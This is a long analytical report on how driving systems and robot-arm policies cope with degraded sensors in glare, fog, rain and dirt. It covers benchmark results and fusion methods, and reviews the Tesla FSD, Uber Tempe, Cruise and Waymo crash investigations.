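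Radar's long wavelength also limits the detail it can capture. The smallest angle an antenna can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that is 0.04 radians, or 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres, about the width of a car. A student project at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) describes the radar data in common driving datasets as sparse and noisy. In the glare example, radar could therefore confirm that something is ahead, but it might not show what the object is or exactly where its edges are.

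### From the fog chamber to the open air

Researchers often measure these effects in artificial weather, since real fog is rare and varies each time. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) compared four automotive lidars in a chamber large enough for a street scene, with two distributions of droplet size and finely adjustable visibility. *REHEARSE-3D* (2026) uses sprinklers on an outdoor track, which can produce rain of 10 millimetres an hour over 112 metres, but 25 millimetres an hour over only 56 metres.

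Two British institutes, the National Physical Laboratory and the Met Office, tested sensors in real weather instead. From January 2022 to March 2024, they used radar, lidar and cameras to observe fixed targets up to 250 metres away, as Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) report in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*. Visibility at the site was below 1,000 metres for 206 hours, roughly 1 per cent of the period. Smith, Dudley and colleagues argue that artificial weather often differs from real weather in its fine structure, its variation from place to place and the distance over which it acts. They note that in one earlier chamber test, the lidar recorded sprinkler water as vertical pillars.

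The results make it harder to set a simple rule for when to stop trusting a sensor. Performance tracked rain rate or visibility in several cases, but water on the sensor's window and on the targets also affected it. Smith and colleagues conclude that it is problematic to name the severity at which a weather condition makes a sensor untrustworthy. Wet surfaces may also explain some of the disagreement about rain. *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation* (2023) found that lidar detected objects less well on a real road in rain of 10 to 40 millimetres an hour, but *Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms* cites evidence that even heavy rain makes little difference. A limit in millimetres an hour could be too strict or too lax, depending on whether the sensor's window is dry or wet.

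The vehicle could instead measure how much range its lidar has lost. *Reading the Fog* (Lee, 2026) does this using the false echoes that other software filters out as noise, because their pattern indicates how dense the fog is. In two recordings from a real vehicle in heavy fog, the method estimated a maximum detection range of about 17 to 19 metres. A car that reacts after half a second and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop within 18 metres only if it is travelling at 43 km/h or less. In a separate set of test scenarios, the method's predictions of the distance at which the lidar would first detect an object were off by an average of 2 metres.

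An estimate of this kind addresses unmodelled ambiguity directly. Smith and colleagues give the example of a camera whose range drops from 100 metres to 20 in heavy rain. The vehicle must not then infer from an empty image that the road beyond 20 metres is clear. The estimate does not show what is on that stretch of road, but the policy can use it to slow the vehicle.

### How a corruption test works

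Weather experiments are slow, so most tests of perception software use artificially damaged input. The tester takes clean input with known correct answers, adds one disturbance at several strengths, and compares the system's scores on the damaged and clean versions. ImageNet-C established this method in 2019 by applying 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths to a standard set of photographs. KITTI-C and nuScenes-C later applied similar damage to driving recordings, including lidar data.

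Simulator tests can help determine when a camera lens needs cleaning. *Evaluation of Camera Recognition Performance under Blockage Using Virtual Test Drive Toolchain* (2023) added simulated dirt to a driving camera's view and found that the software still recognised most objects when the dirt's concentration was 10 per cent or less. It proposes cleaning the lens above that level. Yellow and grey dirt impaired recognition more than black dirt, which suggests that the effect depends on more than the amount of dirt.

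Engineers have tried to handle glare by changing the training data and by processing the images. *GLARE* (2022) collected real pictures of traffic signs in sun glare. Common detectors trained on an older set of traffic signs did much worse on these pictures, and training on glare images improved the results significantly. This training can help only where the saturated image still contains some trace of the sign. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) first processes the image to reduce glare, and reports improvements in detecting and tracking objects, estimating depth and finding lanes.

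Cleaning the image can also destroy information. Ma and colleagues found that learned flare removers sometimes erased or distorted traffic lights, which are also bright spots. They instead leave the image unchanged and train a small network to estimate how much flare affects each detection. A second network uses this estimate and the detector's confidence to calculate a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that combination if a road user is present divided by its probability if not. This is the correction step of the Bayes filter with the sensor's condition included. The method improved a standard detector more than earlier methods did. However, it adjusts only the detector's candidates, so it cannot recover a vehicle for which the detector proposed none.

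### Driving with a damaged camera or lidar

A second sensor helps only if the software can identify which sensor is reliable. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, warn that detectors which fuse camera and lidar data can perform significantly worse when a sensor is faulty. Paek and Kong, in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, attribute this weakness to tightly coupled designs built on the assumption that every sensor keeps working.

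Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, try to solve this by estimating how reliable each small area of each sensor's data is before combining them. During training, a program damages clean input in one of 13 ways, from mud on the lens to a blocked wedge of the lidar's view. It also records how badly it has damaged each pixel, as a number M between 0 (untouched) and 1 (destroyed). The network then learns to output an unreliability value V alongside its interpretation of the scene. Its target is

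V(damaged) = V(clean) · e^(αM)

With α = 3, a destroyed pixel should come out about 20 times as unreliable as a clean one.

The system first multiplies the features from each area by e^(−ηV), where η is a learned positive number, so that unreliable areas count for less. It then divides the overall weight between the camera and the lidar by comparing the 25th percentile of V for each sensor. This percentile stays low as long as a fair part of the view is intact, so mud in one corner does not make the system discount the whole camera. Neither sensor's share can fall below 15 per cent, because even a badly damaged view may contain a lane edge or a traffic light. The system uses the combined features to predict the car's next four positions and how uncertain they are.

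Tao and colleagues ran closed-loop tests, in which the machine's actions change what it observes next, on Longest6, a set of 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres in the CARLA simulator. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every collision or traffic violation. They mainly compared their system with TransFuser, an established system that also combines camera and lidar with learned weights but has no measure of damage.

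| Driving score (out of 100) | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The damaged sensor alone | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Both sensors, equal weight | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Variance-guided fusion | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

The equal-weight system did no better than a system with only the damaged sensor, even though it also had an intact one. Redundancy alone did not help here, but information about where the damage was made a substantial difference. However, the scores varied by 5 to 7 points between runs, and there were only three runs of each. The advantage over TransFuser is 1.7 to 2.6 standard errors, which is good evidence when both sensors are damaged and weaker evidence when only one is. If the other systems were not trained on the artificial faults, some of the new system's advantage may also come from that training rather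 than from how it weights its sensors.

The method is weaker at handling camera faults, the kind the car in the sun faces. When the lidar signal failed completely, the lidar's share of trust fell by 0.47, but when the camera image went completely black, white or snowy, the camera's share fell by only 0.11. Tao and colleagues attribute part of this gap to differences in how the two networks were trained, and recommend a separate sensor-health signal or a fallback policy for total failures. Each fault also lasted for the entire route, so a system with memory would have had no earlier clean frames to use, and the test cannot show what memory would add.

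### Robot arms under changed conditions

Tests on robot arms make it easier to separate missing information from misread information. Most of the recent tests concern *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Their usual benchmark, LIBERO, consists of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate, and the better models now complete well over 90 per cent of them.

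In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one condition of these tasks at a time, such as the camera's position, the lighting, the noise in the image or the arrangement of the objects. According to *DIVA* (2026), the resulting benchmark has 10,030 task variants, 1,601 of them with sensor noise, and the official rules forbid training a policy on any of the changed conditions. The percentages below are success rates from Fei and colleagues' first experiments.

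| Policy | Original | Viewpoint | Light | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| The same without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Moving the camera reduced performance most, although it usually removes little of the information the task requires. A person watching from the new angle would still know where the bowl is. The policy misreads the image because it is *out-of-distribution input*, meaning input unlike anything in its training data. Some of the changes were fairly drastic, though Fei and colleagues call them modest. They moved the camera to as much as twice its original distance, or around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees.

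A second camera can provide useful redundancy if it has a different view. Three policies with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of attempts when the main camera delivered only black images. With both cameras black, success fell almost to zero.

Some policies seemed more robust than they were. Most were fairly insensitive to reworded instructions, so Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, and its performance on one group of tasks barely changed. When they told it to pick up a different object, it tended to go for the original one. Several policies ignored extra objects on the table but failed when the target had moved, which suggests they had memorised where things usually were.

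More varied training helped a great deal with some of the changes. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations under varied conditions. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent with a moved camera, and from 78.6 to 89.3 per cent with image noise. This confirms that the moved camera had been supplying enough information for the task. When the arm started from an unfamiliar position, the rate rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent.

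Policies published in 2026 have improved on the early results, but unevenly. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 98.3 per cent under changed light, 84.0 with noise and 69.7 with a moved camera. *ΔWAM* (2026), which adds a world model, reaches 98.2 per cent under the original conditions and 60.9 with a moved camera.

The newest successor, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers more kinds of bad input. It tested seven policies with 22 disturbances at three strengths, including delayed commands and errors in the robot's measurements of its own position. The policies' success rates ranged from 79 to 97 per cent on clean runs and averaged between 40 and 63 per cent on disturbed runs. Blocking part of the camera's view reduced success the most, to about a third of the clean rate. Noise in the measured position of the robot's hand was next, reducing success to about 39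 per cent of the clean rate.

A wrong reading can harm performance more than a missing one. One policy, CogACT, kept 71 per cent of its clean success rate when the robot's measurements of its own position were missing, but only 41 per cent when the measured position of its hand was noisy. Missing measurements harmed some other policies far more: at the strongest setting, three kept only 0.5 to 7 per cent of their clean success rates, while the other four succeeded about as often as at the milder settings. The difference presumably depends on how much each policy relies on those measurements and whether it can get the same information from the cameras.

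Robustness to one kind of image damage does not imply robustness to another. UniVLA kept 58 to 65 per cent of its clean success rate with random noise, altered brightness or camera shake, but 2 per cent with motion blur. The strength of the disturbance also matters, so a single average for "visual robustness" would hide large differences. The policy π0.5 kept 67 per cent of its clean success rate with mild motion blur, 36 per cent with medium blur and 0.5 per cent with strong blur, while another policy, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68 per cent throughout.

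### Driving questions without an image

A driving model might ignore its camera, much as the robot policies ignored their instructions. DriveBench tests this for vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Some developers hope to use these models to make driving decisions, or at least to explain them. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) asked 12 such models about road scenes, using clean images, images with one of 15 kinds of damage, and entirely black images. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the test is still instructive.

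Image damage lowered the accuracy of human participants considerably and that of most models only slightly. The models also did well with no image, so their smaller drop doesn't show that they were more robust than people. On multiple-choice questions about what objects in the scene were doing, GPT-4o answered 59.0 per cent correctly with clean images and 59.5 per cent with black ones. Guessing would give about 33 per cent, and people with clean images reached 93.3 per cent. GPT-4o's accuracy therefore gives no evidence that it used any information from the image.

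The answers had to come from other sources. The questions often state which camera recorded an object and where it appears in the image, and a model can combine this with general knowledge of traffic. Ordinary driving is also repetitive. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) cites DriveBench's finding that "Going Straight" was the right answer to about 78.6 per cent of the questions about the car's own behaviour in the dataset from which DriveBench drew its questions. A model that always gives this answer looks competent but fails when the road bends. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers in DriveBench to reduce the problem.

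Phi-3 and the largest version of Qwen2-VL had clearly been using the images rather than guessing. Without an image, Phi-3's accuracy fell from 54.5 to 17.5 per cent and Qwen2-VL's from 60.0 to 23.5. Qwen2-VL and GPT-4o would look equally good on an ordinary accuracy table, and only the test with black images shows the difference between them.

Answering from expectation can be reasonable. A Bayes filter relies on its prediction when an observation carries no information, but it also becomes less certain. The models gave no sign of uncertainty unless the question mentioned the damage. When it did, some replied that they could not determine what the object was doing. The scoring counts this reply as an error, although in a car it may be the most useful answer available. Accuracy also fell for most models, by 13 percentage points for GPT-4o with dark images.

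When asked directly, LLaVA-1.5 correctly identified the type of weather damage to the image in more than 60 per cent of cases, yet it answered "Going ahead" whatever the image showed. A car built this way could detect degraded input and still drive as if the road were clear.

### How well the tests predict real driving

Artificially degraded data is only as realistic as its designer's understanding of the sensor allows. Ma and colleagues overlaid flare patterns on clean driving images because large sets of matching pictures with and without flare do not exist. Such overlays do not reproduce everything a real camera does in the sun. For example, many cameras shorten their exposure in bright light, which darkens the rest of the scene. *FogDrive* leaves its radar data unchanged in fog, which is reasonable given the physics, but researchers therefore cannot use the dataset to find weaknesses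 of radar in fog.

How long the damage lasts also matters. A system can average away noise that a test draws anew for every frame, but not errors that persist from frame to frame, as in the earlier glare calculation. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that real faults may differ from theirs in persistence, texture and spatial pattern.

Hardware is another obstacle. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation* (2026), a systematic review, notes that differences in wavelength, pulse energy and scanning pattern make it hard to apply lidar results from one generation of sensors to the next. The three lidars that registered fog at such different visibilities are evidence of this.

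Even a perfectly realistic perception test does not measure crashes. Suppose two detectors get the same score because each misses the vehicle ahead in 5 per cent of the frames during one minute, or 90 out of 1,800. The first detector's misses are isolated, so even a simple tracker can bridge each gap of a thirtieth of a second. The second detector's misses come in one run, so the car travels 75 metres at 25 metres per second without detecting the vehicle. Closed-loop tests like those on Longest6 are much better in this respect because the consequences of a miss affect the result, although the result still depends on how realistically the simulator models the sensors and the other drivers.

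Most tests apply one disturbance at a time, but a low winter sun often comes with a wet road and a dirty lens. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of disturbances, running 2,000 trials for each pair. The model consistently did worse than it would have if the two effects had been independent. A machine that has passed separate tests for glare and spray may therefore still fail when both occur together.

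## What road crash investigations and recalls show

Crash investigations cover real glare, several disturbances at once, and a human driver who is supposed to step in when the software fails, all of which tests usually leave out. If investigators obtain the vehicle's logs, they can also establish whether the software ever received the crucial information.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

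NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in which a car using the system had driven into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the fatal crash involved a 2021 Model Y and the other three Model 3s.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that this step is required before a recall. By the time of the upgrade, the agency had counted nine crashes, still with one death. The investigation had grown from about 2.4 million vehicles to an estimated 3,203,754, partly because it now included newer models.

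The alleged defect had changed too. In 2024 NHTSA described it as a failure of the system's controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In 2026 it described a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. A car could meet the second standard by warning the driver early enough, so the case might lead to better warnings without improving how well the car sees in poor visibility.

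Alerting the driver early enough is hard, though. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle, and its driver needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. The car covers about 62 metres in that time and another 52 while braking at 6 metres per second squared. The alert therefore has to come at least 115 metres before the obstacle, which is 4.6 seconds away at the car's initial speed. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the alerts came immediately before impact or not at all.

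Tesla changed its degradation detection while the cases accumulated. It began developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted the required report on the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. An earlier alert could affect a crash without preventing it, so this is a weak claim even for those three, and Tesla apparently claimed no effect on the other six. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated system and is analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

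These crashes mainly involved missing information, but also unmodelled ambiguity. Glare or dust hid all or most of the vehicle ahead from the camera, and the software then treated the degraded image as an adequate view of the road. A working degradation detector would fix only the second problem.

NHTSA found additional crashes in Tesla's answers but has not published in how many of them FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead and in how many it never detected one. That breakdown may be the most useful information in the case for judging world models, because memory could have helped only in crashes where FSD had detected the vehicle and then lost track of it.

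### What the regulator still did not know

Almost two years into the case, NHTSA still lacked basic facts about the system's perception. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July with 24 requests, the agency asked Tesla for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify an object in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. It also asked how much time passes between the first obscured view, the software's detection of the problem, the alert and the handover to the driver, and which kinds of reduced visibility the system cannot detect at all.

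NHTSA asked Tesla for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses from two versions of its degradation detector, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asked how many training examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust. In effect, the agency was asking for a rough version of the Bayes filter's observation function. It made the request after nine crashes, and Tesla may already have had the figures by then.

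NHTSA also asked Tesla why it had changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. The agency thought that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It quoted 15 of Tesla's public claims and asked whether each was accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, replied to a complaint about fog, rain and direct sunlight that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

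Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), Tesla asked for six more weeks to complete eight of them, and the agency extended their deadline to 23 September. The eight include the crash-by-crash data, Tesla's test results and most of the material on its new way of handling glare. Answers to the questions about detection distance were still due on 12 August.

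*Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, October 2026) described the engineering analysis as under way. News coverage up to late November reported neither a recall nor an end to the case, so it was probably still open at the start of December.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Tesla's basic argument for cameras is that people drive by sight and roads are built for human drivers. On this view, the hard part of driving is interpreting the scene, and money spent on extra sensors does little to help with that. People also crash in low sun, so a camera system does not have to see perfectly in glare to match them. But a driver can lower a visor, shade their eyes or move their head, while a fixed camera is limited to its exposure settings and the view from one position.

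Musk has also argued that additional sensors can make a car less safe. In a 2025 post on X, he asked which sensor a car should trust when radar or lidar disagrees with the cameras, and said that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety. Tesla had some evidence for this. At a 2021 computer vision conference, Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, presented a case in which the radar repeatedly lost and regained a vehicle braking hard ahead. This made the combined estimate of the vehicle's speed jump about, while the camera-only estimate was smoother.

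Disagreement between sensors is a problem for software that cannot estimate when each one is reliable. Tao and colleagues' simulator tests showed this, but also that software can learn to estimate where the damage is. Which sensor it should trust depends on the conditions.

The detector from the earlier glare example illustrates this. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an obstacle is ahead on an ordinary stretch of road. Suppose also that a radar reports an object 95 per cent of the time when one is there and 5 per cent of the time when none is, and that its errors are independent of the camera's. If the radar reports an object and the camera detector does not, the probability of an obstacle is 0.0004 in clear air, where the detector misses 2 per cent of obstacles, and 0.013 in glare, where it misses 70 per cent. With the earlier braking threshold of about 0.01, the car should brake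 in glare but not in clear air.

Even in glare, about 74 of every 75 of these brakings would be unnecessary. (The figures are invented, and a real system would combine many frames before braking.) Drivers call this phantom braking, and manufacturers have a strong commercial reason to eliminate it. Tesla's cars have a history of it. NHTSA opened an investigation of unexpected deceleration in 2022, which eventually covered 695,000 vehicles. The agency closed it on 2 July 2026, the date of its letter about visibility, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

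This decision gives some support to the idea that a car should tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing a vehicle. It applies only to the slowdowns that occurred, though, and a system that braked harder or more often could be more dangerous to the traffic behind it. NHTSA is examining the same trade-off in the visibility case by asking what Tesla changed from April 2023 onwards to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led the system to miss more real hazards.

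#### Photon counting

Tesla's most specific argument concerns glare. According to NHTSA, Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation glare causes in its cameras. Musk described it as a way to bypass the processing that normally turns raw sensor values into a picture for people to look at, although the name suggests a new kind of sensor.

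It is sensible to give a network the sensor's raw values. An image sensor might record 4,096 levels of brightness where an ordinary picture keeps 256. Two bright areas that differ by a few of the finer levels can come out as the same white in the picture, but a network that receives the raw values may still find the edge between them.

Under the data-processing inequality, photon counting cannot recover information that the sensor did not capture. Once a pixel reaches its physical maximum, its raw value is as uninformative as the white in the finished picture. Light scattered by a dirty windscreen can also hide a faint outline before any software processes the image. Photon counting could therefore recover some vehicles hidden by glare, and the important question is how many. It should help less with fog and dust, which block or scatter light before it reaches the camera. In March 2026 NHTSA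 did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it, and in July it was still asking for the test results.

#### The case for another sensor

Supporters of radar and lidar can argue that these sensors have different weaknesses from cameras, and the measurements described earlier support this. If glare kept a car from detecting the vehicle ahead, radar would supply the kind of information it lacked.

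Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles, reports that Tesla removed radar in 2021 against the advice of its own engineers. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, reports that Musk conceded in a private message that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no satisfactory radar existed. If he was right about the radars of the time, evidence for removing a poor radar in 2021 does not settle whether to leave out a good one in 2026.

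Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that NHTSA already has the internal Tesla document and has requested the emails, test records and other material behind it. The agency considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. The public cannot yet check whether the document is the admission its title suggests, a list of incidents in which radar helped, or a proposal that later tests contradicted.

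The case for adding a second kind of sensor is stronger than the case for cameras alone in glare, fog and dust, because the physics is well understood and Tesla has not published photon-counting results that would counter it. It is less clear which design has fewer crashes overall. No public data set compares camera-only cars with otherwise identical cars that also have a modern radar, and the Uber and Waymo failures described below involved vehicles with cameras, radar and lidar.

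#### Version 15

On 21 November 2026 Tesla began distributing version 15 of FSD to a first group of owners, and Musk said a wide release would follow in December. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes. Tesla claims "25x better handling of safety critical cases", and attributes a 25-fold improvement in its "critical intervention rate" to new vision software that it trained on millions of internet videos. It also claims the system is better at avoiding deep standing water and choosing its speed in bad weather.

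These are the company's own figures, and the notes do not give the number of miles, the road conditions or a definition of a critical intervention. They also do not mention glare or fog. If only a small share of the original interventions happened in low sun, the average over all driving could improve 25-fold with no improvement in low sun.

Two other changes could matter when the cameras cannot see the road. Tesla has loosened driver monitoring in the faster driving profiles, although the driver is the last defence if the system loses its view. The new version also generates a live picture of the drive from a virtual camera above the car. The notes do not make clear whether the software fills gaps in the camera data with a plausible road. If it does, a driver in glare could be looking at a clear picture of a road that neither the cameras nor the driver can see.

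### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with no history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software did. The vehicle, which had cameras, radar and lidar, first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph.

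| Seconds before impact | Software's label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
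| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software estimated an object's movement from its earlier positions. But each time the object's label changed, the software stopped using those positions and assumed by default that the object was stationary. If a label lasted long enough for a new history to form, the software predicted the movement that was normal for that label, which for a vehicle or bicycle meant travelling along its lane. It never predicted that the pedestrian would keep walking across the road. The NTSB found that the design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

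The data recorded her movement throughout. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers almost 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, or about two lanes. A Bayes filter would have kept the label and the position as separate parts of the state, so uncertainty about whether the object was a bicycle or a vehicle would not have required discarding its earlier positions. Its steady sideways movement would also have counted as evidence against both standard predictions.

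This is almost entirely a case of unmodelled ambiguity, because the readings fitted several kinds of object and the software assumed only one of them at a time. Misjudged consequences also played a part, since a better model of what pedestrians do would have helped.

Uber was worried about false alarms, so its engineers had programmed the vehicle to wait one second after recognising an emergency before it acted. That delay began 1.2 seconds before the impact. By a rough calculation, braking immediately at 6 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 23 mph. The design also relied on the human operator to brake hard in an emergency that the vehicle could no longer avoid, but the NTSB found that the operator had been looking at a phone.

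Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed. In the company's own simulation, the revised system began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Remembering an object and predicting its path are functions of a world model, but a much simpler system would probably have saved the pedestrian's life. The Volvo that Uber had converted came with an ordinary emergency braking system, which was inactive while Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with that system switched on. It avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

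### San Francisco, 2023: a collision on the wrong side

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at about 19 mph and stopped. It then moved off to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for the two companies, and its 2024 report to their boards includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

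The car's software detected the collision but classified it as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to move out of traffic. That response is reasonable after a scrape from another car but dangerous when a person is underneath. Exponent found that a wide-angle camera on the car's left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning at an unexpected speed, which the software treated as a mechanical fault.

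Here, too, the software failed mainly because it did not model ambiguity. The signs of a collision fitted at least two situations, which called for opposite actions, and the software acted on one of them. Most of her body was also out of the cameras' view, but what remained visible should have been enough to keep the car where it was.

Of the road cases, this one is perhaps the best argument for giving a machine memory. A person had been directly in front of the car a moment before the impact. Since people do not vanish and no later observation showed her moving away, ordinary belief updating would have given a high probability that she was under the car or right beside it. Exponent said that an alert human driver would have known that some sort of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

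A fixed rule could have had the same effect. If the car has collided with something and can no longer account for a person it was tracking, it should stay still until someone has checked. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they responded after a collision, and the change did not require a general world model. A good world model might also cover situations for which nobody had thought to write a rule.

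### Waymo's water, dark signals and closed lanes

In the flood that led to Waymo's recall in spring 2026, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in. This is the clearest road example of misjudged consequences, as opposed to a blinded sensor or a forgotten object, because the software had recognised the hazard and still chose the wrong action.

Cameras and lidar can observe the surface of floodwater, but the danger depends mostly on its depth and current. The US National Weather Service warns that a foot of rushing water can carry away most cars. From a distance, a flood that deep and a harmless film of water may produce the same observation, so this case also involves missing information. A machine with a good model of floods would have treated the depth as unknown and stopped or turned round. Slowing down is a sensible compromise when the risk is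 skidding, but it does little to prevent floating. Waymo also generates floods in simulation, partly because real examples are rare and dangerous to collect.

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's software treated the dark traffic signals as ambiguous, whereas Uber's and Cruise's software had underestimated its uncertainty. Requesting confirmation was reasonable for each car but caused problems when a whole fleet did it at once. A better model aboard each car might have reduced the number of requests by using evidence at the junction, such as how other drivers were taking turns.

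The recall over freeway construction zones is harder to classify because the recall report does not establish whether judgement or perception failed. A car that recognised the closure but drove in to avoid something else misjudged the consequences. If it detected the cones but interpreted the lane as open, the failure was unmodelled ambiguity. Both explanations could apply, either to different cars or even to the same car a second apart.

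Another recall concerned hand signals from police officers. The main problem was probably ambiguity rather than missing information, since the gestures are normally in plain view. A raised arm can mean "stop" to one driver and "wait, then go" to another, depending on where the officer is facing and what the officer has just done. A single frame is a poor basis for telling these apart, and memory of the earlier gestures could help. But the car also needs a rule that an officer's signal overrides a green light, which is different from a prediction about what will happen next.

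In every case outside the Tesla investigation, the machine had some sign of the hazard. The software had detected the pedestrian in Tempe, the collision in San Francisco, the flood water and the dark signals. Another sensor would have helped little in any of these cases. Better memory or prediction could have helped in most of them, which is encouraging for world models, but Uber and Cruise could also have avoided the worst outcome with ordinary engineering.

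### Why these cases cannot give a crash rate

A single well-documented crash can prove that a failure mechanism exists. The Tempe logs show beyond reasonable doubt that a car with radar and lidar can detect a pedestrian for more than five seconds and still hit her. But neither this crash nor a collection of such cases is a sample from which we can estimate how often this happens.

These cases are selected by their outcome. There is usually no public record when a car loses track of the vehicle ahead in glare and finds it again half a second later, when the driver brakes in time, or when the degradation detector works as intended. An investigator who looks only at crashes will therefore find that the safeguards failed nearly every time.

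Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. In August 2025, the agency also opened an audit of Tesla's late crash reports (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Some of the reports had arrived in a single batch, so a rise in one month's count does not necessarily mean that more crashes happened.

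Electrek counted 264 crashes involving driver-assistance systems in Tesla's reports for September 2026, the highest monthly figure in the available data, according to UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, killing three* (2026). One of those crashes had happened on 31 May, when a Model 3 hit an overturned truck on a Florida motorway. Tesla confirmed that a driver-assistance system had been active but withheld the software version and the description of the crash as confidential. The public filing therefore doesn't show whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, or what its cameras could see.

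Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raise the same concern about redacted federal records. In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to NHTSA of dangerous gaps in its data on autonomous vehicles and accused Tesla of using misleading statistics to claim that FSD is safer than human drivers. The gaps make it hard to show that FSD is either safer or more dangerous.

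Companies usually write the first account of a crash. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's initial report to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete reports. Anyone who had classified the crash from that first report would have attributed it to another driver's mistake and missed the Cruise vehicle's own failure.

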